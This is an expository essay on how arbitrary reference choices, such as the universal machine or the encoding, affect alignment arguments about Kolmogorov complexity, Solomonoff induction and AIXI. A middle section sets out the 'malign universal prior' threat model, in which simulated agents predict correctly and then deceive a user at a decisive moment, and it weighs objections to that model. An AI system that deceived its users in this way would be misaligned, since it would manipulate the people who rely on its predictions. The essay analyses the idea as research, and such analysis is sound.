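# How Arbitrary Reference Choices Affect Arguments in AI Alignment

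## What a reference choice is, and what it means for a conclusion to survive one

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue the goals people intend. Many of its arguments rest on a quantity, such as how simple a goal is, how many possible goals share a property, how long a proof is, or how many tokens a model uses in its reasoning. These quantities have a value only once someone chooses a way of writing things down. The length of a goal's description depends on the programming language it is written in, and the number of tokens in a text depends on the tokenizer, the rule that splits text into the units a language model reads and writes.

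A *reference choice* is something an argument must fix before it yields a result, but that the problem does not determine. Often it is a choice of *encoding*, a rule for writing objects (programs, proofs, texts, states, activations) in a given set of symbols or coordinates. Many such choices are harmless. Switching from miles to kilometres changes the number for every distance, but not which of two roads is longer. Other choices reverse the answer, and it can be hard to tell in advance which ones will. The best protection is an *invariance result*, a theorem that a conclusion stays the same, exactly or within a stated bound, when the reference choice changes within a stated class. A counterexample shows that the conclusion depends on the choice.

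### Two descriptions of the same weather

In the 1970s, the philosopher David Miller devised a counterexample to the idea that one false theory can be closer to the truth than another, and that we can measure how close by counting errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it using three weather conditions. Suppose it is actually hot, rainy and windy. Theory A is that it is cold, rainy and windy. Theory B is that it is cold, dry and still. A has one error and B has three, so A looks much closer to the truth.

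We can define two new words. The weather is *Minnesotan* if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and *Arizonan* if it is both hot and windy or neither. Together with "hot", these words can describe every state of the weather that the old vocabulary could.

| | In the old words | Errors | In the new words | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | hot, rainy, windy | 0 | hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
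| Theory A | not hot, rainy, windy | 1 | not hot, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Theory B | not hot, not rainy, not windy | 3 | not hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

Under theory A, the weather is not Minnesotan, because it is rainy but not hot, and not Arizonan, because it is windy but not hot. Under theory B, it is neither hot nor rainy nor windy, which makes it both Minnesotan and Arizonan. A now has three errors and B has one. Only their ranking has changed, since both theories are still false and each row of the table still describes a single state of the weather.

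Logic alone gives no reason to prefer either vocabulary. "Minnesotan" seems like an artificial compound to us, while "rainy" seems like a basic word. But someone who grew up with the new words could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan", and would find "rainy" just as contrived.

Defenders of error-counting can still reply in two ways. First, they can hold that only some predicates match real divisions in nature. This restores the ranking, but anyone who does not yet know which predicates those are cannot estimate which theory is closer to the truth. Second, they can deny that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. Raclavský's *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude Vindicated* takes a related line and treats closeness to the truth as a function of a theory, the truth and a system of concepts. A is closer relative to one system and B is closer relative to another,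 so the contradiction disappears. The logic is correct, but it is little help to someone who wants to know which forecast to trust.

Nelson Goodman raised this worry before Miller did. In 1955 he defined an object as *grue* if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald that anyone has seen is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they make different predictions about the next emerald. Which hypothesis is simpler depends on which words are basic. In a language where "grue" is a basic word, "green" is the one that needs a clause about observation. *Simplicity, Language-Dependency and the Best System Account of Laws* (Wheeler 2016) discusses an argument by David Lewis that takes this point to its extreme. Take any theory, however complicated, and let F be a predicate that applies to things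 exactly when the theory holds. In a language with F as a basic word, the theory can be stated as "everything is F".

The same effect appears with ordinary logical operators. In a language with only OR and NOT, "*a* or *b*" uses one operator, and "not both *a* and *b*" uses three (not *a*, or, not *b*). In a language with only NAND, which means "not both", the counts swap: "not both" takes one operator and "or" takes three. Logicians use both languages, and each can express everything the other can. *Cognitive Thermometers* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) reports the size of the effect across all 65,536 categories definable from four yes-or-no properties. Defining a category takes at most eight symbols with nine operators available, up to sixteen with NAND alone, and up to thirty-five with only OR and NOT.

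### Simplicity measured by programs

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov limited this dependence by using the length of computer programs to measure simplicity. Their method is used in several alignment arguments.

A *universal Turing machine* (UTM) can run any program written for any other Turing machine, provided the program is preceded by a suitable prefix that acts as an interpreter. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object $x$, written $K_U(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$ on a chosen universal machine $U$. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. The results of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because a program that outputs them has to contain roughly the whole list.

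Solomonoff's *universal prior* turns program length into probability. Each program of length $n$ that produces the data contributes $2^{-n}$:

$$P_U(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} 2^{-|p|}$$

Here $|p|$ is the length of program $p$. The sum is the probability that $U$ outputs $x$ if we choose each bit of its program by tossing a coin. The definition requires that no program be the beginning of another, which keeps the total from exceeding one. Short programs dominate the sum, so simple data receive high probability before any evidence.

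Both definitions mention $U$, and there are infinitely many universal machines. The *invariance theorem* bounds how much this matters. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ there is a number $c$ such that, for every object $x$,

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c.$$

The proof starts with a prefix $t$ that makes $U$ behave like $V$, which exists because $U$ is universal. For every program $p$, $U$ run on $t$ followed by $p$ gives the same output as $V$ run on $p$. Let $p$ be the shortest program for $x$ on $V$, which has length $K_V(x)$. Then $t$ followed by $p$ is a program for $x$ on $U$, with length $|t| + K_V(x)$. The shortest program for $x$ on $U$ is no longer than this, so $K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + |t|$. The same argument with the machines swapped gives $K_V(x) \le K_U(x) + |t'|$, where $t'$ is the prefix that makes $V$ behave like $U$. The theorem therefore holds with $c$ equal to the larger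 of $|t|$ and $|t'|$.

The constant $c$ does not depend on $x$. It is the *translation constant*, the length of the interpreter that lets one machine run the other's programs, and it is the same for a single sentence as for a library. Solomonoff called this interpreter, a prefix $t$ added to each program, "translation instructions", as Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) recall in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* For the universal prior, the same prefix gives $P_U(x) \ge 2^{-|t|} P_V(x)$, so a fixed number of bits in complexity becomes a fixed factor in probability.

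### How much room the constant leaves

The theorem's constant matters little for long objects. Kolmogorov's example was the text of *War and Peace*, whose complexity is so large that a few hundred bits either way make no practical difference. Arguments in alignment usually compare two hypotheses or two goals, and the constant can be larger than the difference in complexity between them.

Suppose $c$ is 1,000 bits. On machine $U$, one hypothesis has complexity 5,000 and its rival 5,050. If we weigh each hypothesis by its shortest program, the 50-bit gap gives the first $2^{50}$ (about a million billion) times the weight of the rival. On machine $V$, the first might have complexity 5,600 and the rival 5,200. Both complexities have changed by less than 1,000 bits, as the theorem requires, but the rival now has $2^{400}$ times the weight of the first. Because each complexity can shift by up to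 $c$, and the two can shift in opposite directions, the theorem guarantees that the order stays the same only when the gap is larger than $2c$, here 2,000 bits.

Estimates of $c$ between machines that people would actually use are guesses and analogies, and they differ by a factor of a thousand or more. Kolmogorov expected reasonable candidates to differ by hundreds of bits. Leonid Levin, who proposed a specific machine, thought a few hundred likely and several tens attainable. He also pointed out that complexity often appears in an exponent, as it does in the universal prior, and that in those cases only a constant in the tens of bits is acceptable in practice. Bauwens and colleagues estimate that the constant is roughly the size of an interpreter for one programming language written in another, which suggests 10,000 to 100,000 bits.

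They are also guesses about reasonable machines. Across all universal machines, $c$ has no upper limit. Goertzel (2020) observes in *Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity* that how complex an object must be before the choice of machine stops mattering depends on which machines one compares.

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, gives the cleanest illustration. Start with some ordinary universal machine, $U_{\text{nice}}$. Toss a coin a million times and call the resulting string $s$. With near certainty $s$ has no short program, so its probability on $U_{\text{nice}}$ is about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Now build a second machine, $U_{\text{bad}}$, by these rules:

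- On the one-bit program "0", output $s$.
- On a program that begins with "1", discard the "1" and do whatever $U_{\text{nice}}$ does with the rest.
- On any other input, give no output.

$U_{\text{bad}}$ is universal, because it can run any program for $U_{\text{nice}}$ with one extra bit. But the program "0" contributes $2^{-1}$ to the probability of $s$, and any program for $s$ inherited from $U_{\text{nice}}$ adds a little more, so the probability of $s$ rises from about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ to above one half.

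Every string other than $s$ has exactly one more bit of complexity under $U_{\text{bad}}$ than under $U_{\text{nice}}$, and half the probability, so a test that did not involve $s$ would reveal nothing wrong. The example is consistent with the invariance theorem because $U_{\text{nice}}$ needs an interpreter that contains $s$ to imitate $U_{\text{bad}}$, which makes the translation constant for this pair about a million bits.

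Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, regard such machines as a philosophical nuisance, since a designer would need to know the string beforehand to build one. That seems right for a million random bits, but it is less reassuring for a gap of 50 bits. If a programming language's standard library happens to include a routine that one hypothesis needs, it could make that hypothesis 50 bits shorter, and nobody would call such a language absurd.

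The theorem concerns strings, so applying it to emeralds, goals or weather also requires an arbitrary choice of encoding. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik argue that the constant only moves the arbitrary choice from the description language to the encoding of objects, and that different encodings can change which objects come out simpler. They are right, but the effect is bounded if a program can convert one encoding into the other. The proof above then applies again, with the length of the converter in place of the length of the interpreter. Nobody can compute $K$, so researchers use compression algorithms as stand-ins, and the bound does not extend to these.

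### Grades of survival

Conclusions hold up under a change of reference choice to different degrees, and five grades are enough to sort the cases in alignment.

A conclusion can survive *exactly*, meaning that every permitted choice gives the same answer. One example is whether an infinite sequence of bits is random (Landsman, 2026, *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy*). The sequence is random if there is some number $d$ such that, for every $n$, the first $n$ bits have complexity at least $n - d$. Using a different machine to define complexity may require a different $d$, but it cannot change whether a suitable $d$ exists, because the invariance theorem guarantees that every complexity shifts by at most a fixed amount.

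Complexity itself survives a change of reference machine *up to a constant*. By the invariance theorem, an object's complexity changes by no more than a bound that doesn't depend on the object. This is enough for comparing two long novels, but it may be useless for comparing two goals whose complexities differ by 50 bits.

Some conclusions survive only in the limit. Two reasoners who start from universal priors on different machines will almost surely agree as their data grow without end, but Neth (2022) stresses in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that this does not remove their early disagreements. After seeing any finite number of green emeralds, for example, one of them may still expect the next to be blue.

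Other conclusions survive *only among encodings judged reasonable*. Rathmanner and Hutter assume that natural machines can interpret one another with short programs, which would keep the constant small. They concede that "short" must mean short on some agreed machine, and that choosing the most natural machine for this is circular. Müller tried to derive a natural machine from the mathematics and proved that his method fails. A conclusion that holds only for reasonable encodings is only as good as the judgement of which encodings are reasonable, and that judgement should be stated with it.

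The last grade is *none*, which includes Miller's ranking of the two weather theories and the probability of Müller's string. Bauwens and colleagues give a purer example, in which every complexity is even on some universal machines and odd on others. On these machines, whether an object's complexity is even or odd depends only on the choice of machine.

A conclusion's grade is relative to a class of permitted changes, and choosing a different class can change the grade. There are 40,320 ways to label the eight possible states of Miller's weather with three yes-or-no words. If the only permitted changes are to reorder the words or replace a word with its opposite ("dry" for "rainy"), 48 labellings remain. Theory A has one error and theory B has three on all of them, so the ranking survives exactly. The ranking fails if the class also includes labellings that use "Minnesotan".

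## Prediction with the universal prior, and whether simulated agents could bias it

*Solomonoff induction* is prediction with the universal prior. After each observation, we discard every program whose output conflicts with the data and predict the next symbol by the combined weight of the programs that remain. This method has the strongest guarantee against a bad choice of machine of all the uses of program length discussed so far.

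### A limit on total error

Suppose a source $\mu$ generates the data. It can be deterministic or involve chance, as long as a program can compute its probabilities. Up to a constant factor, the universal prior is a weighted average $\xi$ of all such sources, in which $\mu$ has weight $2^{-K_U(\mu)}$. Since $\mu$ is one of the terms in the average, $\xi(x) \ge 2^{-K_U(\mu)}\mu(x)$ for any data $x$. The logarithm of $\mu(x)/\xi(x)$ therefore never exceeds $K_U(\mu)$ bits, however long the data. The expected squared error is at most $\ln 2$ times the expected value of this logarithm, so

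$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\sum_a \big(\mu(a\mid x_{<t})-\xi(a\mid x_{<t})\big)^2 \;\le\; K_U(\mu)\ln 2 .$$

The inner sum compares the true and predicted probabilities of each possible next symbol $a$, given the preceding data $x_{<t}$. If the data are bits and the next bit is certain, a prediction of 50% has a squared error of 1/2. A deterministic source with a complexity of 1,000 bits therefore allows at most 1,386 predictions this bad in the whole infinite sequence. The bound assumes only that the source is computable, and Rathmanner and Hutter regard this assumption as very weak.

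On another machine $V$, the complexity of $\mu$ is at most $c$ bits higher, where $c$ is the translation constant, so the limit rises by at most $0.69c$. This increase doesn't depend on the number of observations, but it can be large. If $c$ is 10,000 bits, the low end of the estimate by Bauwens and colleagues for two programming languages, the new limit allows almost 14,000 more predictions that are no better than a coin toss, so the theorem guarantees nothing to someone with only a few hundred observations.

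Neth gives an example in which a two-line Python program prints zeros forever and a six-line program prints ten zeros and then ones. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the second program is shorter. After ten zeros both programs fit the data, so the odds between them are still the prior odds. If the gruesome machine makes the second program 5 bits shorter, those odds are 32 to 1 in favour of the second program, which predicts a one next. An eleventh zero refutes that program, but the machine may also have a short program for eleven zeros followed by ones. The limit on total error prevents this from continuing forever, because the errors on an endless run of zeros total at most 0.69 times the complexity of that run on the gruesome machine.

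With unlimited data, some conclusions are the same on every machine. Rathmanner and Hutter show that if every raven a computable source produces is black, the probability of "all ravens are black" almost surely approaches one. They leave open whether the universal prior gives the hypothesis the right degree of support after finitely many ravens, when the choice of machine matters.

### Predictors that only approximate the prior

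Nobody can compute the universal prior exactly. In 2024 Grau-Moya and colleagues proposed approximating it by training neural networks on the outputs of random programs. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out how the error limit changes for such a predictor. They define $\eta$ as the number of bits by which the network's expected training loss over a whole sequence exceeds that of the exact prior.

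The network's extra squared error, averaged over sources weighted by the prior, is at most $\eta \ln 2$. The guarantee for a single source $\mu$ is far weaker, because total error can be of order $K(\mu) + \eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$. Li and Teng proved that for infinitely many sources, some predictor within $\eta$ of the exact prior has an error this large.

Their proof relies on data that begin with a rare string. Suppose the data from some source always begin with a string that has a probability of about one in a billion under the exact prior. If we replace a perfect predictor's next million predictions after that string with coin tosses, its expected training loss rises by at most about 0.001 bits (a million bits times one in a billion), because the string almost never comes up in training. But the source always produces the string, so the predictor makes a million worthless predictions every time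 it is used on that source.

The same weakness appears when the machine changes. Suppose we train a network on programs for $U$ and then judge it on sources weighted by their complexity on $V$. A source's complexity can be $c$ bits lower on $V$, which multiplies its weight by $2^c$. The total that normalises the weights can shift by another factor of $2^c$. The weight of a source can therefore be up to $4^c$ times what it was in training, and Li and Teng's limit on the extra average error is of order

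$$c + 4^c\,\eta .$$

For the exact prior, $\eta$ is zero and only the usual constant remains. For a trained network, the guarantee keeps its form but weakens exponentially with the translation constant $c$ when the machine is changed. At 30 bits, within the range that Levin thought attainable, $4^c$ is about $10^{18}$. At 100 bits it is about $10^{60}$, and no training run will bring $\eta$ low enough to compensate. These figures are upper limits, and the loss for a particular pair of machines may be much smaller.

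Li and Teng's analysis of mixed training data suggests a less demanding protection. If a share $\lambda$ of the training data comes from the sources that matter, the extra error on them is of order $\log(1/\lambda) + \eta/\lambda$, however rare they were before. Training a network half on programs for $U$ and half on programs for $V$ therefore multiplies $\eta$ by 2 instead of $4^c$. This only helps with machines the trainer thought of in advance.

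### Neth's dilemma

The usual answer to machine-dependence is that universal priors almost surely agree in the long run. This follows from a 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins, which applies because all universal priors give positive probability to the same events.

The usual answer to the complaint that the prior is uncomputable is to approximate it, for example by ending the search for short programs after a fixed time. Neth's dilemma is that this answer cannot be combined with the earlier one, because computable approximations need not converge with each other.

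The reason is a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence in which each bit is the one the predictor gives the lower probability, or zero if there is a tie. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. But the predictor never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2, so it assigns probability zero to the sequence as a whole.

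Every computable predictor therefore rules out some computable sequence, and two predictors can rule out different ones. A predictor that always answers 50% rules out the infinite sequence of zeros, while another computable predictor can be certain of it. If both see only zeros, they will disagree by the same amount for ever. Neth also cites a 2018 theorem by Nielsen and Stewart that if one reasoner gives positive probability to something the other rules out, the first must give positive probability to the two moving towards *maximal* disagreement as their shared evidence grows.

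We could restore convergence by accepting only approximations that rule out the same sequences. But that would assume that certain computable patterns never occur, and the point of the universal prior was to avoid such assumptions. Another reply is that an agent can hold the exact prior and use the approximation only to calculate. Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold a prior it cannot compute. Even if it could, its actual predictions and its disagreements with other agents would come from the approximation.

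Neth shows that approximations are not guaranteed to agree, which is weaker than showing that sensible approximations disagree in practice. But Putnam's construction restricts Li and Teng's result. For any computable predictor, it produces a computable sequence on which the predictor's squared error is at least 1/2 at every step, so its total error is infinite. Li and Teng proved that a finite $\eta$ keeps total error finite on every computable source. Therefore, no computable predictor can have a finite $\eta$ over an unending sequence, so their guarantee covers working predictors only for data of a fixed length.

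### How agents could get into the prior

In a 2016 blog post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior is *malign*. He claimed that for some important predictions, much of the prior's weight belongs to programs containing intelligent agents, who choose the program's output to influence whoever relies on it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) gives the fullest version of the argument. The argument applies, for example, to someone who uses the universal prior to predict what a camera will record and will base an important decision on the prediction. It has five steps.

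1. **Some short programs produce universes with intelligent life.** The universal prior penalises the length of a program and ignores its running time, so a short program can simulate a universe for as long as life needs to evolve. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. The shortest known programs for it take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. With a starting pattern and a rule for reading output, Xu guesses 10 to 1,000 bytes for a universe with intelligent agents. *This step measures program length on a particular machine.* The 90-byte spread between languages is a factor of $2^{720}$ in weight.

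2. **The agents gain control of the program's output.** They spread through their universe, learn its physics and work out which places a short output rule would read, such as a cell near the starting pattern. Then they take control of those places. *Which output rules are short depends on the machine.*

3. **The agents predict correctly until it matters.** They look for universes where someone relies on the universal prior, and they output the data that this person has seen so far. The program keeps its weight while its predictions are right. At the decisive moment the agents output whatever serves their own goals. One might think that a program that turns deceptive must be longer than one that stays honest, but the agents decide on the deception themselves, so the program doesn't have to spell it out. *No lengths are at stake here beyond those in the other steps.*

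4. **The agents' program is about as short as the honest one.** The honest program has to specify the physics of the user's universe and then pick out one camera in it, which may take many bits. *This step compares two program lengths on the user's machine.*

5. **The agents concentrate on users they can influence.** They have to spread their output over all the sequences they hope to affect, so each one gets more weight if there are fewer of them. They can ignore users whose machine makes the agents' universe long to describe. Xu guesses that this leaves between one in a million and one in a billion. They can also ignore unimportant decisions, which leaves perhaps one in a thousand. Together these savings are worth 30 to 40 bits. *This step again depends on program lengths, because it selects machines on which the agents' universe is short.*

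The limit on total error doesn't refute the argument, because it doesn't restrict when the errors occur, and agents who wait for the right moment may need only one wrong prediction.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, put the fourth step into symbols in a reply that Wyeth (2025) quotes in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Call the user's universe Predictoria and the agents' universe Adversaria, and suppose that both have the same laws of physics $P$ but different starting conditions. The two programs then have lengths of roughly

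$$K(P) + K(\text{start}_{\text{Pred}} \mid P) + K(\text{location of the user}),$$

$$K(P) + K(\text{start}_{\text{Adv}} \mid P) + K(\text{location of a simulated user}).$$

The vertical bar means "given", so the middle terms count only the bits needed once the physics is known. The bits needed to specify the physics cancel on every machine. If Adversaria runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria, and each has about as much weight as the original, the simulations together have a trillion times the original's weight, a gain of about 40 bits.

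Gains of this size decide the outcome only if the rest of the comparison is close to even, and the invariance theorem doesn't help establish that. Both programs have to account for the same observations, which Xu guesses would fill at least a million bytes, so the outcome depends on a small difference between two very large numbers. A translation constant of a few hundred bits could reverse it.

### What the agents would have to know about the machine

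Supporters of the argument have a reason to think it survives a change of machine, since some universes are short to describe on any machine. If a few of those contain agents who want to influence users of that machine, changing the machine changes only which agents have the influence. Xu makes a similar point against the objection that the influence of agents with opposed goals would cancel out. Weight falls exponentially with description length, so the simplest universe containing such agents may dominate on any given machine.

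This cannot hold for *every* universal machine. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) proved in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that the universal priors are exactly the weighted averages of all the sources, with any positive weights that a program can approximate from below. Some universal machine therefore has a prior that gives 99% of the weight to the true source and shares out the rest as usual. On that machine, all rival programs together start with 1%, and the agents' influence is negligible. Another machine gives the 99% to one universe full of agents, which keeps that weight for as long as the agents predict correctly.

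Both are legitimate universal machines but, as with Müller's machine, nobody could build the safe one without already knowing the answer. The malign prior claim can therefore hold at most for machines judged reasonable, and nobody has calculated the relevant program lengths for any of them.

The agents also need to know which machine the user has. Christiano addressed this about five years after the original post, in a discussion titled *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*. He imagined that our civilisation discovers its physics is a Turing machine with 22 states. We then simulate vast numbers of other civilisations and learn that perhaps one in a million defines simplicity using something like Turing machines. Because our physics is so short in those terms, we have a clue that we may be living inside such a civilisation's universal prior, and also a clue about which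 machine it uses.

The rule that turns a simulated universe into output is harder for the agents inside it to discover, because output leaves no trace in the simulation. A critic in the same discussion gave an example with 80 output instructions, each of which can write a zero, write a one or do nothing. That makes $3^{80}$ possible rules, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. The critic argued that no amount of intelligence reduces this uncertainty, so the agents can only guess.

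Christiano agreed that the agents would not know the rule, but replied that the honest program has the same problem. Nobody designed the camera to be found by a simple rule, so a rule that reads the magnetisation of one moving hard drive needs a great deal of extra code. He argued that the agents can ignore rules that nobody could influence and target many of the others at once, by producing the highest-energy events in their universe, arranging matter into star-sized patterns or building a quadrillion cameras.

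I find no flaw in the critic's count, but Christiano is right that it doesn't decide the question, because only the difference between the two programs matters. But how common each kind of output rule is among short programs depends on the machine, and both sides rely on intuition about how common they are.

Uncertainty about the machine could also serve as a defence. Xu proposes making the choice of machine depend on very precise historical data. Agents who could not predict the choice would lose most of the savings in the fifth step. The defence fails if some universes have enough computing power to simulate that history, or if agents in different universes can coordinate.

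### Objections, and a critic's change of mind

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a more basic problem in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. The agents live inside a computable program, so although they can influence the universal prior, they cannot compute it or simulate anyone who uses it. They can at best simulate someone who uses an approximation. If that approximation runs the agents' own program, they are simulating themselves, with a slowdown at every level. By the time their simulation reached the moment when the user reads their output, that moment would be far in their own past. A practical approximation would also favour fast programs, so it would give little weight to the agents' program, which is very slow because it has to simulate a whole universe first.

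Commenters replied that prediction doesn't require a full copy. An expert who advises a government can guess how officials will weigh the advice without simulating the government, and chess programs choose good moves even when they model the later replies as random. Nostalgebraist answered that a small approximation error can completely change the behaviour of a system that contains itself. The commenters also discussed *reflective oracles*, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device, and that randomise when a definite answer would be contradictory. One commenter suspected that agents who relied on such a device could transmit only noise, another disagreed, and both wanted a formal model. Until someone builds one, the objection leaves a gap in the argument, because the third step assumes that the agents can anticipate the user's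 situation.

Others think the danger has little to do with the universal prior. Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, says a more general argument can replace the part about Solomonoff induction. Vanessa Kosoy, in a review posted under Xu's essay, says three things are enough to create the danger: a preference for simple explanations, enough reasoning power to work out what other universes contain, and hypotheses that directly describe the agent's own observations. Such hypotheses must explain both the world and why the agent sees it from its particular position. Simulators who focus on that position can supply a simple explanation of why the agent occupies it.

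A similar point about *embeddedness*, the condition of being part of the world one reasons about, changed Wyeth's mind. Wyeth had thought that the universal prior reasons well, so if it gives weight to being in a simulation, we should too, and there is no attack. But Solomonoff induction has no built-in expectation that a computer inside the world is making the predictions. The data could just as well come from the inside of a star or from a cloud of dust. The honest program therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to a reasoner. Adversaria can leave out most of these bits, because its inhabitants only bother to simulate decision-makers. We already know that we are reasoners, so we would not give Adversaria this advantage ourselves.

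A different machine could reduce this advantage. If its language had a short built-in instruction for "a sensor attached to a reasoner", the honest program would no longer have to include the definition. But someone would first have to write that definition as a program, and no ordinary machine contains one.

Wyeth now considers the argument free of obvious logical flaws but guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice. Adversaria would have to be simple, evolve intelligent life without a hard-coded recipe for it, and do so early, since a pointer to a very late time may be long. Its inhabitants would need enormous computing power and a strong wish to influence other universes. Adversaria would also lose weight each time its inhabitants might have intervened but did not.

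One commenter on Wyeth's post suggests replacing the exact prior with equal weight on all programs up to a fixed length and running time. This predictor is computable, and the commenter notes that it keeps a version of the error limit, relative to any program within those cut-offs, and is roughly invariant to the choice of machine. Another commenter objected that a search over so many programs might find a capable predictor with its own goals. Such a program could predict well and choose when to make its first false prediction, because the error limit restricts only the total error.

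## AIXI, intelligence scores and the search for a natural universal machine

*AIXI*, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, extends Solomonoff induction to agents. It is an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, and researchers use it to reason about how very capable AI systems might behave. Changing the reference machine can do far more damage to AIXI than to a predictor. The limit on total error protects a predictor because its predictions do not affect which data it receives, whereas AIXI's actions do.

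### The agent and the score

At each step, AIXI takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history. An *environment* $\nu$ is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given the history and the latest action. The *value* $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected total reward from following $\pi$ in $\nu$, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

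AIXI isn't told which environment it is in, so it averages over every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. Each environment $\nu$ has weight $2^{-K_U(\nu)}$ in the resulting mixture $\xi$, and AIXI is the policy with the highest value in $\xi$.

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter used the same average to measure intelligence, which they took to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The *Legg-Hutter intelligence* of a policy is

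$$\Upsilon_U(\pi) = \sum_\nu 2^{-K_U(\nu)}\, V_\nu^\pi = V_\xi^\pi .$$

A policy scores well if it earns high rewards in many environments, and simple environments count most. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition if the same machine $U$ defines both AIXI and the score.

### Why acting removes the protection

A predictor that wrongly assigns 99% probability to the next bit being a one will correct itself when a zero follows. Suppose instead that an agent assigns 99% probability to the hypothesis that opening the left door means zero reward forever. It opens the right door and learns nothing about the left one, so it still assigns 99% to that hypothesis and has the same reason to avoid the left door next time.

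AIXI keeps part of the predictor's guarantee. While it follows its policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value, but it has no similar guarantee for the actions it avoids. Laurent Orseau had already shown that AIXI fails to become optimal in some computable environments, even in the long run. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed two universal priors under which AIXI can behave arbitrarily badly.

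### The indifference prior

Their *indifference prior* is for an agent that cares only about its first $m$ steps. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. Take an ordinary machine $U$ and build a machine $U'$ that treats the first $m$ bits of every program as a key $s$. If bit $t$ of the key is 1, $U'$ flips the agent's action at step $t$. It then runs the rest of the program, $p$, on $U$ with the altered actions:

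$$U'(s_{1:m}\,p,\; a_{1:t}) = U(p,\; a_{1:t} \text{ xor } s_{1:t}).$$

The universal prior weights programs as if their bits came from coin tosses, so every key has the same weight. Each action therefore has an even chance of being flipped, and is equally likely to come out as 0 or 1 whatever the agent chose. Averaged over the keys, the agent's actions have no effect on what it observes or the rewards it receives. Experience doesn't help, because $U'$ uses each bit of the key only once. All policies have the same value, so AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

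Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural. All its programs are longer than $m$ bits, and the construction stops working if the agent's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same.

### The dogmatic prior

The *dogmatic prior* is harder to dismiss. Choose any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, and a small number $\varepsilon$. Let $\nu_\pi$ be an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture $\xi$ for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the first deviation, it gives zero reward forever, which Leike and Hutter call "hell". Now define a new mixture,

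$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu_\pi + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

This is a legitimate universal prior, because it still gives every environment positive weight. (The weights may add up to less than one.)

While the agent follows $\pi$, the two parts of $\xi'$, $\nu_\pi$ and $\xi$, assign the same probability to everything it sees, so no observation can change the odds between them. The agent's probability stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\nu_\pi$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$.

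Suppose that after some history $h$ the agent can still expect a value above $\varepsilon$ from following $\pi$, so that $V_\xi^\pi(h) > \varepsilon$. If it deviates, it gets nothing in $\nu_\pi$ and at most 1 in $\xi$. Therefore

$$\text{value of deviating} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1 \;<\; \varepsilon \;<\; V_\xi^\pi(h) \;\le\; \text{value of following } \pi .$$

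The action that $\pi$ prescribes is the only optimal one. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent is 99% sure that any deviation leads to hell, and it follows $\pi$ as long as it expects at least about 1% of the maximum reward from doing so.

Leike and Hutter apply this to standard problems. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, AIXI can get stuck on a policy that is right only a third of the time, which is worse than guessing. When it chooses repeatedly between slot machines, it can stay forever with any machine that sometimes pays out. However, an agent that maximizes only its next reward predicts sequences well, because a threat about future rewards does not affect its choices.

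The same change of prior barely affects prediction, though it can make an agent lose almost all the reward it could have earned. Since $\xi'$ contains $\xi$ with weight $\varepsilon/2$, switching to it adds less than 8 bits to a predictor's total log loss when $\varepsilon = 0.01$. By the limit on total error, that allows about ten more predictions no better than a coin toss.

### What this does to the intelligence score

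AIXI has the highest score on its own machine, but it can score almost as low as possible on another. To show this, Leike and Hutter start with the policy that minimises expected reward on the other machine and so has the lowest score there. No program can compute this policy, but a program can store its first $k$ actions in a table, and discounting makes later rewards almost irrelevant. If we make AIXI dogmatic about the stored policy, its score on the other machine falls to within any chosen distance of the minimum.

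We can also keep AIXI fixed and change the score. We define an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever, and give this environment a weight of $1-\varepsilon$. AIXI then scores at most $\varepsilon$, while every policy that takes a different first action scores at least $1-\varepsilon$.

In the other direction, any computable policy, even doing nothing, comes within $\varepsilon$ of the highest score on some machine, because we can choose a prior that is dogmatic about that policy.

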